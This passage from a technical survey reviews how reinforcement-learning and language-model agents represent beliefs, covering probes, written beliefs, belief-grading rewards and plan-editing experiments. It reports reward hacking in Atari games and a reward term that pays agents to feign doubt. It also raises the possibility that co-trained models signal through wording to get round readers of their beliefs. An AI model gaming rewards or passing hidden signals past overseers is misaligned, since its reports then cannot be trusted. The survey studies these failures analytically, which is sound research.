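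Sun and colleagues take the harm at both extremes as a sign that the slots need to respond to the situation. The harm could also occur because holding $p$ at exactly 0 or 1 for a whole battle puts the network in a state that was rare or absent in training. Forcing $p$ also doesn't erase the slot, because both vectors still change with the agent's history.

The evidence that the slots affect play is stronger than the evidence that their names are accurate. All five enemies are the same type of unit, so the labels don't explain why the slot for enemy 3 matters so much more than the one for enemy 5. The agents may attack the enemies in a particular order, or the slot may contain other information. Sun and colleagues followed the enemy 1 slot through one battle. Its activation fell as enemy 1 moved away, rose when it was near, and dropped sharply when it died. This supports the name, but a change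 in win rate doesn't show whether overwriting the slot changed how the agents treated enemy 1.

### Removing a belief for good

Delfosse and colleagues changed the list of concepts itself. Their Atari agents, called SCoBots, choose actions based on the properties of objects and the relations between them. A decision tree makes the final choice, so a person can follow each decision step by step. In Pong, the tree showed that the agent was positioning its paddle by the height of the opponent's paddle and largely ignoring the ball. This worked because the computer opponent follows the ball, so the height of its paddle and the height of the ball have a correlation of 0.996.

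To confirm this, Delfosse and colleagues made the opponent invisible but let it keep playing. The agent's play fell to the level of random moves. Conventional deep-learning agents failed in the same way, although maps of which parts of the screen influenced their decisions had highlighted the ball and both paddles. This test changes the agent's input instead of a belief, but both kinds of change test what the policy depends on.

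Delfosse and colleagues then removed the opponent from the list and retrained the agent. The new agent could play whether or not the opponent was visible. In ordinary Pong it scored 17.5, compared with 17.2 for the old one, so the score alone would not have revealed the problem. Because retraining gives the policy time to adapt, it shows that an agent can learn the game without a certain fact, while overwriting tests whether an existing policy depends on that fact.

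Removing a belief doesn't help when the problem is the reward. In Kangaroo, agents got more reward for punching monkeys on the lowest floor than for climbing to rescue the kangaroo's child, so they stayed there. Delfosse and colleagues added a reward for moving toward the child, calculated from the named positions, and the agents then completed the level. In Skiing, a reward based on the distance to the next two flags taught the agent to stop between them, so Delfosse and colleagues added another reward for speed.

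## Can a language-model agent act on beliefs written in words?

The belief variables described so far come from a fixed list chosen before training. A language model can write its beliefs as sentences, so an agent that notices water on the detour can add "the detour is flooded" even if nobody planned for floods. *ABBEL* (Lidayan, Bjorner and colleagues, 2025) replaces an agent's memory of past events with a written belief.

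At each step, a program calls the same language model twice. In the first call, the model receives the rules of the task, the old belief, the last action and the new observation, and writes an updated belief. In the second call, it receives only the rules and the updated belief, and chooses the next action. The program discards everything else, so the agent never sees earlier observations again.

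One example is Wordle, a game in which the player has six guesses to find a five-letter word and learns after each guess which letters are right. The secret word is GUARD, and the agent's written belief is that the word contains R but not C, O, N or Y. The agent guesses STARE and learns that A and R are in the right places and that S, T and E are absent. The new belief adds these facts, and the agent makes its next guess from the text of that belief alone.

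Dropping the history matters because everything the agent knows about the past then has to come from its written belief. A full record of the game would act like a residual, letting the agent get the same information without using the belief. Lidayan and colleagues also tested agents that kept both, and DeepSeek R1 tended to ignore its written belief and work out the situation again from the record.

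The text can also contain plans, though. In a game of twenty questions, Gemini 2.5 Pro ended one belief with a plan to ask about embroidery next. The second call could follow that plan without using any of the 15 facts listed above it.

### How written beliefs go wrong

Lidayan and colleagues tested three models from 2024 and 2025 on five tasks, with 40 games of each. Agents with only a written belief performed worse than agents that saw the full history, by up to 50% with DeepSeek V3, 58% with DeepSeek R1 and 17% with Gemini 2.5 Pro. The beliefs were wrong most often in Wordle and in Mastermind, a code-breaking game, where each update takes careful reasoning.

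The two main causes of wrong beliefs were bad reasoning about the new observation, such as assuming that a code could not repeat a digit, and false recall of earlier events. In one Mastermind game the code was 4518, and the agent guessed 4517 and learned that three digits were in the right place and the fourth was absent. Together with its earlier belief, this left 4518, 4527 and 4537 as possible codes. But R1 made up feedback from a guess it had never made, and its new belief left out 4518, the correct code.

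An agent with the full history could have checked that memory, but an agent with only the belief can't do so until a later observation contradicts it, and by then it may have used too many guesses.

A reader can't always tell where a written belief went wrong. In one game of twenty questions, the answer was "waistcoat". After 15 questions, both agents held clear, detailed beliefs that were false: R1 believed that the object was a strapless bridal top, and Gemini believed that it was a short-sleeved shirt worn with a tuxedo. Another language model was answering the questions, so the error could have come from its answers or from how the agents interpreted them.

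### Why success is a weak teacher

Training can improve an agent's written beliefs, but rewarding only success may not be enough to do so. Zou, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *On Information Self-Locking in Reinforcement Learning for Active Reasoning of LLM agents*, trained a model to question a simulated patient and choose a diagnosis. Replacing all the patient's answers with "unknown" lowered the model's score from 41 to 31 before training, but only from 61 to 56 after training. The trained agent was better at the task but depended less on the patient's answers and stuck more closely to its first opinion.

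Zou and colleagues explain this as two problems that reinforce each other. A good question gets no credit if the agent ignores the answer, and an agent that asks poor questions gets few useful answers to learn from. Their remedy is to have the agent report its confidence in each candidate answer after every reply. Training adds credit to updates that raise its confidence in the true answer and subtracts credit from updates that lower it. In an episode with two rises and four falls, each rise gets $+\tfrac12$ and each fall gets $-\tfrac14$, multiplied by a constant, so the total credit in the episode doesn't change. They give similar credit for asking informative questions.

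Zou and colleagues trained a model to infer a user's preferences. When rewarded only for success, it scored 18%. Credit for good questions raised this to 32%, and adding credit for good belief updates raised it to 80%. On medical diagnosis, the same three training methods scored 51%, 57% and 61%. But on the easier of two troubleshooting tasks, adding credit for beliefs lowered the score from 44% to 41%. The gains may also be partly luck. When the researchers randomly flipped half the credits in the preference task, which should make them useless, the model still scored 30%, compared with 18% when rewarded only for success.

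This credit depends only on the direction of an update. If the lamp is unlit, lowering the probability that the door is locked from 0.5 to 0.01 gets as much credit as lowering it to the correct value of 0.22. Cross-entropy would have penalized the overconfident answer of 0.01.

### Grading the belief itself

Lidayan and colleagues grade the content of each belief. For every belief in an episode, the model writes a second one from the same starting point. A grader scores both, and training makes the higher-scoring one more likely. The model also gets its usual reward for success.

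Their first grader is for a game with a three-digit lock whose digits are all different. A program works out from the agent's guesses which digits are still possible in each position. A second language model converts the written belief into the same format, and the belief scores 1 if it matches the program's result exactly and 0 otherwise. Grading stops at the first wrong belief so that the agent isn't punished repeatedly for one mistake. The belief is graded against what the evidence supports rather than the true code, much as Nguyen and colleagues trained on the belief state.

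These are the average numbers of wrong guesses for two sizes of the same model, on a harder version of the game with letters:

| Agent | 7 billion parameters | 14 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Full history | 9.7 | 8.3 |
| Written belief, rewarded for success only | 10.8 | 9.8 |
| Written belief, also graded | 9.0 | 8.3 |

Grading closed the gap, and the graded agents used at most about half as much memory as agents with the full history. But the grader can give full marks to a belief that has lost information. Suppose the first guess is 0, 1, 2, and the agent learns that 0 is in the code but not in first place, and that 1 and 2 are absent. Only 84 codes fit these clues, but the lists of possible digits for each position allow 294, because they don't record that the code must contain 0.

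The second grader needs no knowledge of the task. It measures how well the model could reconstruct the latest observation $o_t$ after reading the new belief:

$$\text{grade}(b_{t+1}) = \log \pi(o_t \mid \text{rules},\, b_t,\, a_t,\, b_{t+1}).$$

Here $b_t$ is the old belief and $a_t$ is the last action. If the old belief already makes the observation predictable, repeating the observation in the new belief can add little to the grade. The program caps the grade so that the model doesn't optimize for it alone.

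Lidayan and colleagues used this grader in a task where the agent questions a simulated user and then writes a short program. They report in their introduction that grading cut the gap with the full-history agent from 21% to 8%. In their detailed results the gap fell less, from 12% to 8% in tests passed and from 20% to 9% in tasks fully solved, so the figures in the introduction seem to combine the two measures. Tests passed rose from 45.5% to 47.9%, a gain small enough to be chance across five training runs. The rise in tasks solved, from 31% to 36%, is more convincing, and the graded agents needed half as many training steps.

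This grader gives higher scores to beliefs that record an observation than to beliefs that draw a conclusion from it. In the door example, the agent needs to know that "the door is probably locked", but this belief would score lower than "the lamp was lit", which lets the model reconstruct the observation perfectly. This probably does little harm in the programming task, where the agent mostly needs to know what the user said.

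### Claims with certainty labels

A plain summary tends to give one version of the facts and leave out the uncertainty. In *Agent-BRACE*, Singh, Khan and colleagues (2026) have the agent write a list of separate claims, each with one of seven labels: confirmed, almost certain, probable, possible, unlikely, doubtful or unknown. One language model writes the list and another chooses the action. The second model also receives the current observation, so it could go through a door it can see without using any claim about the door.

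Here is a belief from one of their text-based games, before and after the agent opens a door in a pantry:

| Claim | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| The agent is in the pantry | Confirmed | Confirmed |
| There is an exit to the south | Possible | Confirmed |
| The plain door is open | – | Confirmed |
| There is a shelf, which is empty | Probable | Probable |
| Whether there is anything on the shelf | Unknown | Unknown |
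| The agent is carrying nothing | Confirmed | Confirmed |
| Where the cookbook is | Unknown | Unknown |

The label for the exit changes correctly, and the agent goes south. The two claims about the shelf contradict each other, even though the game had already reported to the agent that the shelf was empty. A single variable for "the shelf is empty" would prevent this contradiction, though its value could still be wrong.

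The belief writer first learns the format from examples by GPT-5.4 mini. Both models then train by PPO. The one that acts is rewarded only for success, while the belief writer's reward is

$$R = r_{format} \times \tfrac{1}{4}\,(r_{track} + r_{correct} + r_{diverse} + r_{success}).$$

The format term is zero for a badly formed belief, which cancels everything else. The success term is larger the earlier the belief comes in a winning game. Another language model acts as a judge and counts claims to compute two of the others:

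$$r_{track} = \frac{N_{new}}{N_{new}+N_{missing}}\left(1-\frac{N_{stale}}{N_{total}}\right), \qquad r_{correct} = \frac{N_{right}+\tfrac12 N_{partial}}{N_{checked}}.$$

Suppose an observation contains two new facts, the belief records one of them, and one of its ten claims is now out of date. The tracking term is then $0.5 \times 0.9 = 0.45$. For the correctness term, the judge compares the claims with the true state of the game. A true claim with a badly chosen label gets half credit, and a false claim gets none, whatever its label.

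Unlike cross-entropy, this rule doesn't reward honest uncertainty. When the lamp is lit, the claim "the door is locked" is false 27% of the time, and a false claim scores zero whether the agent called it "possible" or "confirmed". The judge also doesn't receive the agent's observations, so it can't reliably tell whether "confirmed" was justified.

The diversity term makes this worse because it is highest when the agent uses all seven labels equally often. Suppose an agent has directly observed seven facts and correctly labels them all "confirmed". If its tracking and success terms are 1, its reward is $(1+1+0+1)/4 = 0.75$. If it used each label once instead, the correctness term would fall to 4/7 but the diversity term would rise to 1, giving a reward of 0.89. Singh and colleagues added this term to keep the agent from using one label for everything, but it also rewards the agent for expressing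 doubt about facts it has observed.

### Does success depend on correct beliefs?

Singh and colleagues trained the agents on quests, in which the agent moves through rooms and finds objects. They then tested them on harder quests, treasure hunts and cooking. These are the average success rates for models with 3 and 4 billion parameters:

| Agent | 3 billion | 4 billion |
|---|---|---|
| No written belief, trained by PPO to output actions | 58.3% | 74.0% |
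| Agent-BRACE | 72.8% | 79.3% |
| Same, with only "confirmed" and "unknown" as labels | 68.3% | 65.3% |
| Same, with the belief writer rewarded only for success | 71.3% | 60.8% |
| Same, with the belief writer's training frozen | 51.3% | 56.7% |
| Frozen writer that produces a plain summary | 39.4% | 45.3% |

Written beliefs helped on average, but the larger model scored lower at cooking with them (69.0%) than without them (75.5%). Singh and colleagues treat the plain summary's low score as evidence that labels help. However, the plain summary not only lacked labels but also came from a frozen writer. Comparing it with the frozen writer that used labels is fairer, and reduces the difference from 33 or 34 points to about 12.

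When Singh and colleagues rewarded the belief writer only for success, and not for correct beliefs, the smaller model's score fell by just 1.5 points. The larger model's score fell by 18.5 points, but the change had also removed the rewards for format and diversity. When they removed only the two reward terms scored by the judge, the larger model's overall score fell by 4 points, while its success at cooking rose from 69% to 82%.

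An agent can therefore succeed without being rewarded for correct beliefs. Its beliefs might still have been correct, since rewarding success creates some incentive for accuracy. The agent might also have relied on the current observation. None of these comparisons tests whether the agent acts on a false belief when given one.

### Reading the labels

Singh and colleagues also convert the labels to probabilities, such as 0.75 for "probable", and compute the Brier score, the average squared error. It fell from 0.40 at the start of an episode to 0.28 by step 14. That is still worse than 0.25, the score for always answering 50%, although they describe it as well below 0.25.

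Part of the problem is that the conversion from labels to probabilities counts "unknown" as zero, although claims labeled "unknown" were true 68% of the time in early steps and 54% in later ones. For claims from later steps, a probability of zero gives an average squared error of 0.54, while a probability of 50% would give 0.25.

The fall in the score is also weak evidence that the agent became better calibrated. The share of claims labeled "confirmed" grew from 21% to 52%, and at least 95% of those were true. That growth alone would lower the score from 0.40 to about 0.26, even if the other labels stayed as unreliable as before. The most useful result is that "confirmed" and "almost certain" can largely be trusted, although this comes from the same kind of judge that set the rewards in training.

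### Leaving the belief to a program

A program can instead calculate the belief and leave the language model only to choose the action. *Belief-State Engine* (Chattopadhayay and Halder, 2026) tests this on the tiger problem from the first section, where opening the wrong door carries a penalty of 100. The program applies Bayes' rule exactly and gives GPT-4o the resulting probabilities without the history. The paper compares this setup with a GPT-4o agent that saw only the latest observation and another that kept its own written belief.

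Both of those agents opened a door after the first sound in every game, and each chose correctly in 32 of 40. The agent with the calculated belief listened 1.45 more times on average and chose correctly in 38. The prompt told GPT-4o to maximize its immediate reward, and by that standard opening a door is better than listening only if the probability of being right is above 0.9. The exact probability matters because one sound gives 0.85 and two matching sounds give 0.97, but someone might describe either as "probably on the left".

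The agent with the written belief, GPT-4o, chose correctly 32 times out of 40, while guessing would give about 20, so it was evidently using the sound. Its recorded belief didn't show this and scored as exactly 50/50 throughout, possibly because the scoring counts a belief without usable numbers as 50/50. This is a reason for caution when reading such beliefs.

Chattopadhayay and Halder also switched off the part of the program that uses observations, so the calculated belief stayed at 50/50. GPT-4o then kept listening until time ran out in 23 of 25 games. This change effectively overwrote the belief, so the result is good evidence that the model acts on the probabilities it receives.

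The advantage over the other agents is less certain. In a separate run of 25 games with the same prompt, the agent with the calculated belief chose correctly only 84% of the time. In a larger task, where the agent attacks a network of six computers, the average return was −2.8 with the calculated belief, 7.9 with the written one and −5.4 with neither. The uncertainty ranges overlap heavily, so these results don't support the abstract's claim of better returns in both tasks.

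In *Towards a Belief-Based World Model for LLM Agents* (Kumar, Kumar and colleagues, 2026), the agent decides when to consult the belief. In a simulated house, it can ask where the spray bottle is, and a program lists the likely places with a probability for each. Seven equally likely places get 0.14 each. If the agent searches one and doesn't find the bottle, the other six get 0.17 each. Asking takes no time in the game.

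They tested three language models on household tasks, science experiments and a grid world. Adding both the belief and a check for impossible actions helped in every case. Sonnet 4.6, the strongest of the three, improved little on the household tasks and science experiments because it already solved most of them, but it improved substantially in the grid world.

A program that remembered only what the agent had seen helped less than one that also listed where unseen objects might be. The list came from the game's rules about where objects can appear, so part of the benefit came from extra information. In one task, Sonnet had to find an egg that was in the garbage can. Without the belief, it searched shelves and drawers where the game never puts eggs, and ran out of time.

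When some places were much more likely than others, knowing the probabilities helped agents solve tasks sooner. Agents that received only a shuffled list of possible places took longer, but solved about as many tasks in the end as those that also received the probabilities.

### What words gain and lose

Written beliefs don't need a complete list of variables in advance, but in practice designers still guide what they cover. The instructions in Agent-BRACE require claims about the agent's location, exits, relevant objects, possessions and progress. Without both this guidance and the examples from GPT-5.4 mini, the larger model's average success fell from 79.3% to 69.3%. The programs that calculate beliefs do need a fixed list, because someone has to write down every possible state or location.

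An open list also lets the agent leave things out. In a question-answering task, Lidayan and colleagues penalized long beliefs to save memory. The agent answered about as many questions as before, but it stopped listing what it still didn't know. In one shortened belief, it compared the height of 110 West 7th Street when the question was about 200 West Street.

Beliefs written in words are also harder to check than a variable with a 0/1 label, because a sentence has to be interpreted before it can be compared with the facts. Agent-BRACE uses another language model to interpret the sentences, and that model can make mistakes.

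A word also doesn't have one fixed meaning. When the detour in the door problem carries a penalty of 5, the threshold for trying the door is 0.75. Both 0.73 and 0.80 could reasonably be called "probable", but they fall on opposite sides of that threshold, so the right action differs. Two models that train together can also develop a private meaning for a word, as the agents in GRAIL did with "left". If claims labeled "unknown" are usually true, the acting model can learn to treat them as likely, while a person reading the word would not.

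Sentences also leave far more room for leakage than a number between 0 and 1. In both ABBEL and Agent-BRACE, the reward for success reaches the model that writes the belief, which Oguntola and colleagues took care to prevent. That model could learn to signal that a guard is present by writing "the door is probably locked" instead of "it is probable that the door is locked". One way to test for this is to reword the beliefs without changing their meaning and see whether the agent still chooses the same actions.

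## Do agents hold beliefs that nobody named, and do they act on them?

Designers made a place for the belief variables and written beliefs described so far. The network's other units, which have no names, can also contain information about the environment. Researchers look for this information with probes, which are small classifiers trained to read a fact from a finished network's activations, the numbers its units produce as it runs.

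### How a probe differs from a belief variable

Suppose a policy for the door problem has no belief variable. A researcher runs it for many episodes and saves its activations $\mathbf{h}$ together with the true state of the lock. The researcher then chooses weights $\mathbf{w}$ and a constant $c$ so that

$$\Pr(\text{locked} \mid \mathbf{h}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\mathbf{w}^{\top}\mathbf{h}+c)}}$$

fits the labels as well as possible. This is a linear probe, because it only adds up weighted activations before converting the total to a probability. The policy's own weights stay fixed throughout.

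The probe can learn from the same labels and loss as a belief head, so its ideal output is also a posterior, such as 0.73 when the lamp is lit. But the action network takes a belief variable as input. The policy doesn't use the probe's output, so overwriting it would not affect the agent's actions. However, a probe can test for any fact that someone has labels for, including one that nobody thought of while building the agent.

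A successful probe shows that the activations contain the information, but not that the agent acts on it. Suppose a policy always takes the detour, but one of its units happens to copy the lamp. A probe on that unit would output exactly 0.73 and 0.22, matching the best possible belief variable, even though the lamp has no effect on what the agent does.

The probe may also contain some of the knowledge attributed to the agent. The controller in the tiger problem stores only $d$, how many more times it has heard the tiger on the left than on the right. A linear probe fitted to $d$ would learn the probability $1/(1+e^{-1.73d})$ that the tiger is on the left. That is the correct posterior, but the 1.73, which reflects how reliable the sounds are, is in the probe and not in the controller. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) points out that a supervised probe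 can leave it unclear whether the knowledge is in the agent, in the probe, or in the two together.

As a precaution, researchers often train a second probe on the agent's raw observation. If it does as well as the probe on the activations, the fact was easy to work out from the input, and the first probe's success is only weak evidence about the agent.

### Reports that run beside the policy

An early experiment in *Machine Theory of Mind* falls between a probe and a belief variable. Its maze agents could see only a small area around themselves. The researchers added an output to each agent's memory that gave a probability for every possible location of the four objects and the subgoal, and trained this output on the true locations alongside the policy.

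The reports behaved as beliefs should. An agent's report changed when objects swapped places in its view, but not when they swapped out of view. Agents with a narrower view were more likely to report false beliefs. A separate network could learn to predict an agent's reports after observing only how it moved.

But the researchers note that these reports did not cause the agents' actions. The reports and actions both came from the same memory, as in Nguyen and colleagues' robots. Training the reports may also have changed what the memory stored, so the experiment doesn't show what the agents would have tracked without that training.

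### What reward alone puts into memory

Lambrechts, Bolland and Ernst (2022), in *Recurrent networks, hidden states and beliefs in partially observable environments*, trained recurrent networks, which carry a memory from one step to the next, to estimate the value of each action. The networks learned from reward and never received labels for anything hidden in the environment. The researchers calculated the correct belief state separately and, at intervals during training, measured its mutual information with the network's memory.

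One environment is a T-shaped maze. The agent's first observation shows whether a treasure lies up or down at the far end of a corridor, and the agent has to remember this until it gets there. It receives a reward of 4 for finding the treasure and a penalty of 0.1 for bumping into a wall. In a harder version, the agent moves in a random direction 30% of the time. In the other environment, Mountain Hike, the agent climbs toward a summit and observes only a noisy measure of its altitude. A variant also hides which way the agent is facing at the start.

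Lambrechts and colleagues tried five kinds of recurrent network and trained each four times. In every environment, the memory came to contain more information about the belief state as training went on, and networks with more of this information tended to earn more:

| Environment | Linear correlation with return | Rank correlation with return | Least information in the best policies |
|---|---|---|---|
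| T-maze, corridor of 50 | 0.82 | 0.64 | 5 bits |
| T-maze, corridor of 100 | 0.53 | 0.67 | 5 bits |
| T-maze, 50, random moves | 0.55 | 0.64 | 4.5 bits |
| Mountain Hike | 0.59 | 0.30 | – |
| Mountain Hike, unknown direction | 0.60 | 0.62 | – |

A bit is the information in the answer to an evenly balanced yes-or-no question. The shorter maze has 102 states before the end, so the memory could contain at most $\log_2 102 \approx 6.67$ bits about the belief. The best networks reached about 6.5 bits.

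This is much more than the agent needs to act. The best policy is to walk down the corridor and turn the way the first observation indicated, which takes one bit of memory. The other 5.67 bits concern how far along the corridor the agent is. Tracking position still helps the network estimate returns, which it is trained to do, because a treasure 50 steps away is worth less than one a step away. Each step of delay multiplies the reward by 0.98, so the value is about 1.5 at the start of the corridor and 4 at the crossroads. Lambrechts and colleagues point out that estimating action values usually takes more information about the past than choosing the best action does.

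They also tested whether the networks discard irrelevant information. They added variables to each environment that drift at random and don't affect reward, and gave the agent noisy observations of them. During training, the memory gained information about the relevant variables and lost some about the irrelevant ones. Some irrelevant information remained, however, and with four irrelevant variables in the T-maze, the memory still contained more information about them than about the maze, because random drift produces so much information to record. The amounts also kept changing long after the agent had learned the best policy.

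Information can be in a network because training put it there or because training hasn't yet removed it, and probing can't show which. The correlations with return don't settle whether the agents use the information either. They combine measurements from different stages of training, and almost anything that improves with practice would rise along with return. Nobody edited the memories to see whether the agents acted differently.

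### What a capable agent has to know

Richens and colleagues give a theoretical argument that some unnamed knowledge is unavoidable. They consider agents that are given a goal and can achieve many different ones, including some that take many steps. They prove that such an agent's policy contains a model of its environment, in the sense that someone could work out the environment's transition probabilities just by giving the agent goals and recording its choices.

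The method offers the agent a choice between two incompatible goals. Suppose a stiff door opens on 35% of tries. Before making 20 tries, the agent must choose whether its goal is for the door to open at most $k$ times or more than $k$ times. The chance of at most 6 openings is 0.42 and the chance of at most 7 is 0.60. An agent that chooses well therefore picks "more than $k$" when $k$ is 6 or less and "at most $k$" when it is 7 or more. Someone who sees only these choices can infer that the door opens about a third of the time.

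If $P$ is the true probability of a transition and $\hat P$ is the estimate, the theorem guarantees that

$$|\hat P - P| \le \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}.$$

Here $n$ is the number of steps in the longest goals the agent can handle, and $\delta$ is its failure rate, meaning that its chance of success on every goal is at least $1-\delta$ times the best possible. For the stiff door, with $n = 100$ and $\delta = 0.1$, the estimate is off by at most about 0.07. The longer the goals an agent can pursue, the more accurate the model it must contain. Richens and colleagues also prove that an agent that handles only immediate outcomes need not contain a model.

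The theorem covers how the environment works, such as how often a stiff door opens, but not what the agent believes at a given moment, such as whether this door is locked now. It also assumes that the agent can see the whole state. Richens and colleagues say that it proves the policy encodes a model, not that the agent uses one to plan.

Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, extends the result to agents that can't see everything and that choose partly at random, provided that $\delta$ is below one half. Cifuentes points out that the result holds even if every state looks the same to the agent, because the goals refer to the true states. An agent can then achieve a goal without being able to tell that it has done so. After its opening choice, it can pursue these goals optimally by moving at random, so it has to know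 the odds but not where it is. If the goals referred to observations instead, an optimal agent wouldn't need to know the underlying environment.

### Plans inside a Sokoban agent

The best evidence that an agent uses something nobody named comes from Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. Boxes can't be pulled, so one bad push can make a level impossible. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) examined a recurrent agent that had learned the game from reward and had no built-in way to simulate future moves.

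They trained linear probes to predict, for each square of the board, the direction from which the agent would next step onto it and the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it. Either answer could be "never". Both are facts about the agent's own future rather than hidden parts of the present state, since the agent can see the whole board. The probes were therefore a way to look for a plan.

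Each probe received only the 32 activations belonging to one square, and it did far better than probes that received the raw board. Together, the probes' predictions across squares usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets. When the researchers made the agent wait five steps before moving, the decoded plans became more accurate during the wait.

Bush and colleagues then changed the plan. A probe has a weight vector $\mathbf{w}_k$ for each answer $k$, and adding that vector to a square's activations $\mathbf{g}$ pushes them toward that answer:

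$$\mathbf{g}' = \mathbf{g} + \mathbf{w}_k.$$

The researchers designed levels that the agent could solve by a short route or a longer one, and it normally took the short one. They added the vector for "never" along the short route and a vector pointing toward the longer route at its start. In the network's last layer, these edits led the agent to solve the level by the longer route in 98.8% of levels for the agent's own route and 80.6% for a box's route. Vectors of similar size from untrained probes succeeded in 27.8% and 4.1% of levels, respectively. In the first layer, edits to a box's route succeeded in 56.2% of levels, compared with 31.5% for the untrained vectors.

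The agent did what the labels predicted and then solved the puzzle, so it acts on the decoded plan, even though no designer gave the plan a variable.

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, studied the same type of agent without probes. Its memory has 96 channels, each holding one number for every square of the board. They inspected every channel and found that many could be read directly. For example, one might be active on the squares from which the agent will push a box to the right. They sorted the channels into 59 that store routes and 37 others.

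To test this division, they erased what a group of channels had stored from the previous step and let the network recompute what it could from the current observation. Erasing the 59 route channels cut the share of levels solved by 57.6%. Erasing the other 37 channels cut it by 10.5%, compared with 41.3% for 37 randomly chosen route channels. Editing the channels for box movements made the agent take a chosen alternative action 86.3% of the time, compared with 82.5% for editing along a probe's direction.

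Taufeeque and colleagues could not label 21 of the 37 other channels. They looked at every channel in a small network playing a game with simple rules, yet more than a fifth of its memory remained unexplained. The 10.5% loss suggests that these channels are less important for long plans, but it doesn't show that they are idle, because the test removed only what they had carried over from earlier steps.

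Probes can also find goals that were never labeled in the training data. In *Emergent temporal abstractions in autoregressive models enable hierarchical reinforcement learning* (2025), a network learned to predict the behavior of agents pursuing a series of unlabeled subgoals in a grid. Linear probes identified the current subgoal with about 30% accuracy in the early layers and about 50% from the middle of the network on. At 50% accuracy, such a probe would be a poor basis for judging any single decision.

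### When information doesn't lead to good actions

Agents with nearly equal probe scores can differ widely in performance. *Decision-Metric Alignment in Latent World Models* (2026) compares planners on a simulated pushing task. The planners choose actions by predicting the future inside a learned summary of the scene. In four versions, a linear probe could recover the state of the scene from the summary almost equally well, accounting for 89 or 90% of its variation, but success rates ranged from 49% to 93%. The probe did detect the failure of a fifth version, which succeeded 2% of the time because its summary had collapsed and lost nearly all the information. Probes can therefore reveal that an agent lacks information it needs, but they may reveal very little about how well it uses the information it has.

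In *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried to measure directly whether agents act on their beliefs. Their agent is gpt-oss-20b, an OpenAI language model with public weights. It plays a text version of DoorKey, the key-and-door task described earlier, on a 9-by-9 grid. At each step it receives the whole grid and is told whether it has the key, but it gets no record of earlier steps. It writes out its reasoning and then moves left, right, up or down. The study covers 200 games and 3,194 decisions.

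The agent can see everything, so missing information can't explain a false belief. It could still make a bad move because it misread the grid, preferred the wrong outcome, or failed to act on what it had read correctly.

### The belief-action gap

The measure combines a belief with a set of values. The belief, $\hat q(s)$, is a probability for each possible state, which the researchers read from the model's activations with probes for the agent's position, the key and the door. The value $g(s)$ is a score for how much the agent seems to want to be in state $s$. If $T(s,a)$ is the state that action $a$ leads to from state $s$, the gap for the chosen action $a_t$ is

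$$R = \max_{a'}\, \mathbb{E}_{s\sim\hat q}\bigl[g(T(s,a'))\bigr] - \mathbb{E}_{s\sim\hat q}\bigl[g(T(s,a_t))\bigr].$$

The first term is the average value of the best action under the belief, and the second is the average value of the action the agent took. The gap is zero if the agent took the best action given its belief and values.

In the original door problem, for example, the payoffs can serve as the values. When the lamp is lit and the belief is 0.73, trying the door is worth −4.5 on average and the detour is worth 2. An agent that takes the detour has a gap of 0, and one that tries the door has a gap of 6.5. The gap is still 6.5 if the door turns out to be unlocked, because it is calculated from the belief, not the outcome.

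A companion measure is the value of knowing the state before choosing. An agent that knew the state of the lock would earn 10 in 27% of cases and 2 in the rest, an average of 4.2. This is 2.2 more than the detour is worth. Adding this to the gap between the detour and the door gives 8.7, the total expected loss of an agent that tries the door compared with one that always knows the state. Okcu and colleagues give their own invented example, in which the belief is spread over nine grid cells. Moving right is worth 2.47 and moving up is worth 3.95, so an agent that moves right has a gap of 1.48.

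A language model doesn't come with a list of payoffs, so the researchers inferred the values from its choices. They fitted scores assuming that the model chooses each action with probability proportional to $e^{g}$, where $g$ is the score of the state the action leads to. If one neighboring cell scores 1 more than another, the model should move to it about 2.7 times as often.

### What reasoning changed

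Okcu and colleagues compared the model at two moments. For the "before" condition, they made it choose an action immediately after reading the grid. For the "after" condition, they let it finish its reasoning. The probe accuracies below are for states that the probes had not encountered in training:

| Measure | Before reasoning | After reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Door status read correctly | 100% | 88.6% |
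| Key possession read correctly | 100% | 89.5% |
| Exact position read correctly | 34.8% | 13.1% |
| Belief-action gap | 0.467 | 0.268 |
| Value of knowing the state | 0.214 | 0.314 |
| Total expected loss | 0.681 | 0.582 |

After reasoning, the model's actions fitted the decoded belief better, even though the belief had become less precise. Okcu and colleagues conclude that reasoning doesn't improve consistency simply by making the model's belief about the grid more precise.

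The probes read the last three tokens (words or pieces of words) before the action, and the model can still use the grid in the text. The lower probe accuracy therefore doesn't have to mean that the model lost any information.

The fall in the gap is hard to interpret because a more spread-out belief can shrink the gap by itself. Suppose the probe's reading in the door example fell from 0.73 to 0.5, while the agent still tried the door. The gap would fall from 6.5 to 2, and the value of knowing the state would rise from 2.2 to 4. This is the same pattern as in the table, with no change in the agent's behavior. The problem remains in the 2,465 decisions where every probe was correct. The gap fell from 0.514 to 0.288, but the decoded beliefs were still more spread out after reasoning.

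The inferred values are also rough. They predicted 29.2% of the model's actions in new states before reasoning and 45.2% after, while random guessing among the four directions would predict 25%. Part of the larger gap before reasoning could therefore come from values that describe the model's preferences poorly. The gap fell by 43%, but the total expected loss fell by only 15%.

A control experiment supports the broader claim that the agent has information it doesn't act on. In a separate grid with four rooms, the researchers trained the same kind of value model to predict the best move instead of the agent's actual move, and its accuracy rose from 45.4% to 96.0%. The activations evidently contain enough information to work out the best move. However, the best moves should be easier to predict anyway, because they follow a regular pattern while the agent's choices are partly random.

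### Blocked paths and changed minds

Okcu and colleagues also asked the model direct questions about the grid, such as whether the cell to its left is a wall. In three cases where the model had moved the agent into an obstacle, it correctly answered that the way was blocked. The researchers took these cases from 13 decisions they had picked mainly for being failures, so they don't show how often this happens. They also asked the questions in a separate run, so the model may have worked out the answer only when asked, not when it chose the move.

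The direct questions revealed information that the probes missed. In 15 matched states, the model's answers about walls were right for every direction, while the probes' accuracy was between 73% and 100%. A probe's failure to find a fact is therefore weak evidence that the model can't use it.

To find out when the model settles on an action, the researchers interrupted its reasoning at many points and forced it to choose. The preferred action typically settled about halfway through. When the written reasoning also stated a decision, the preference had nearly always settled before the statement, by a median of 523 tokens.

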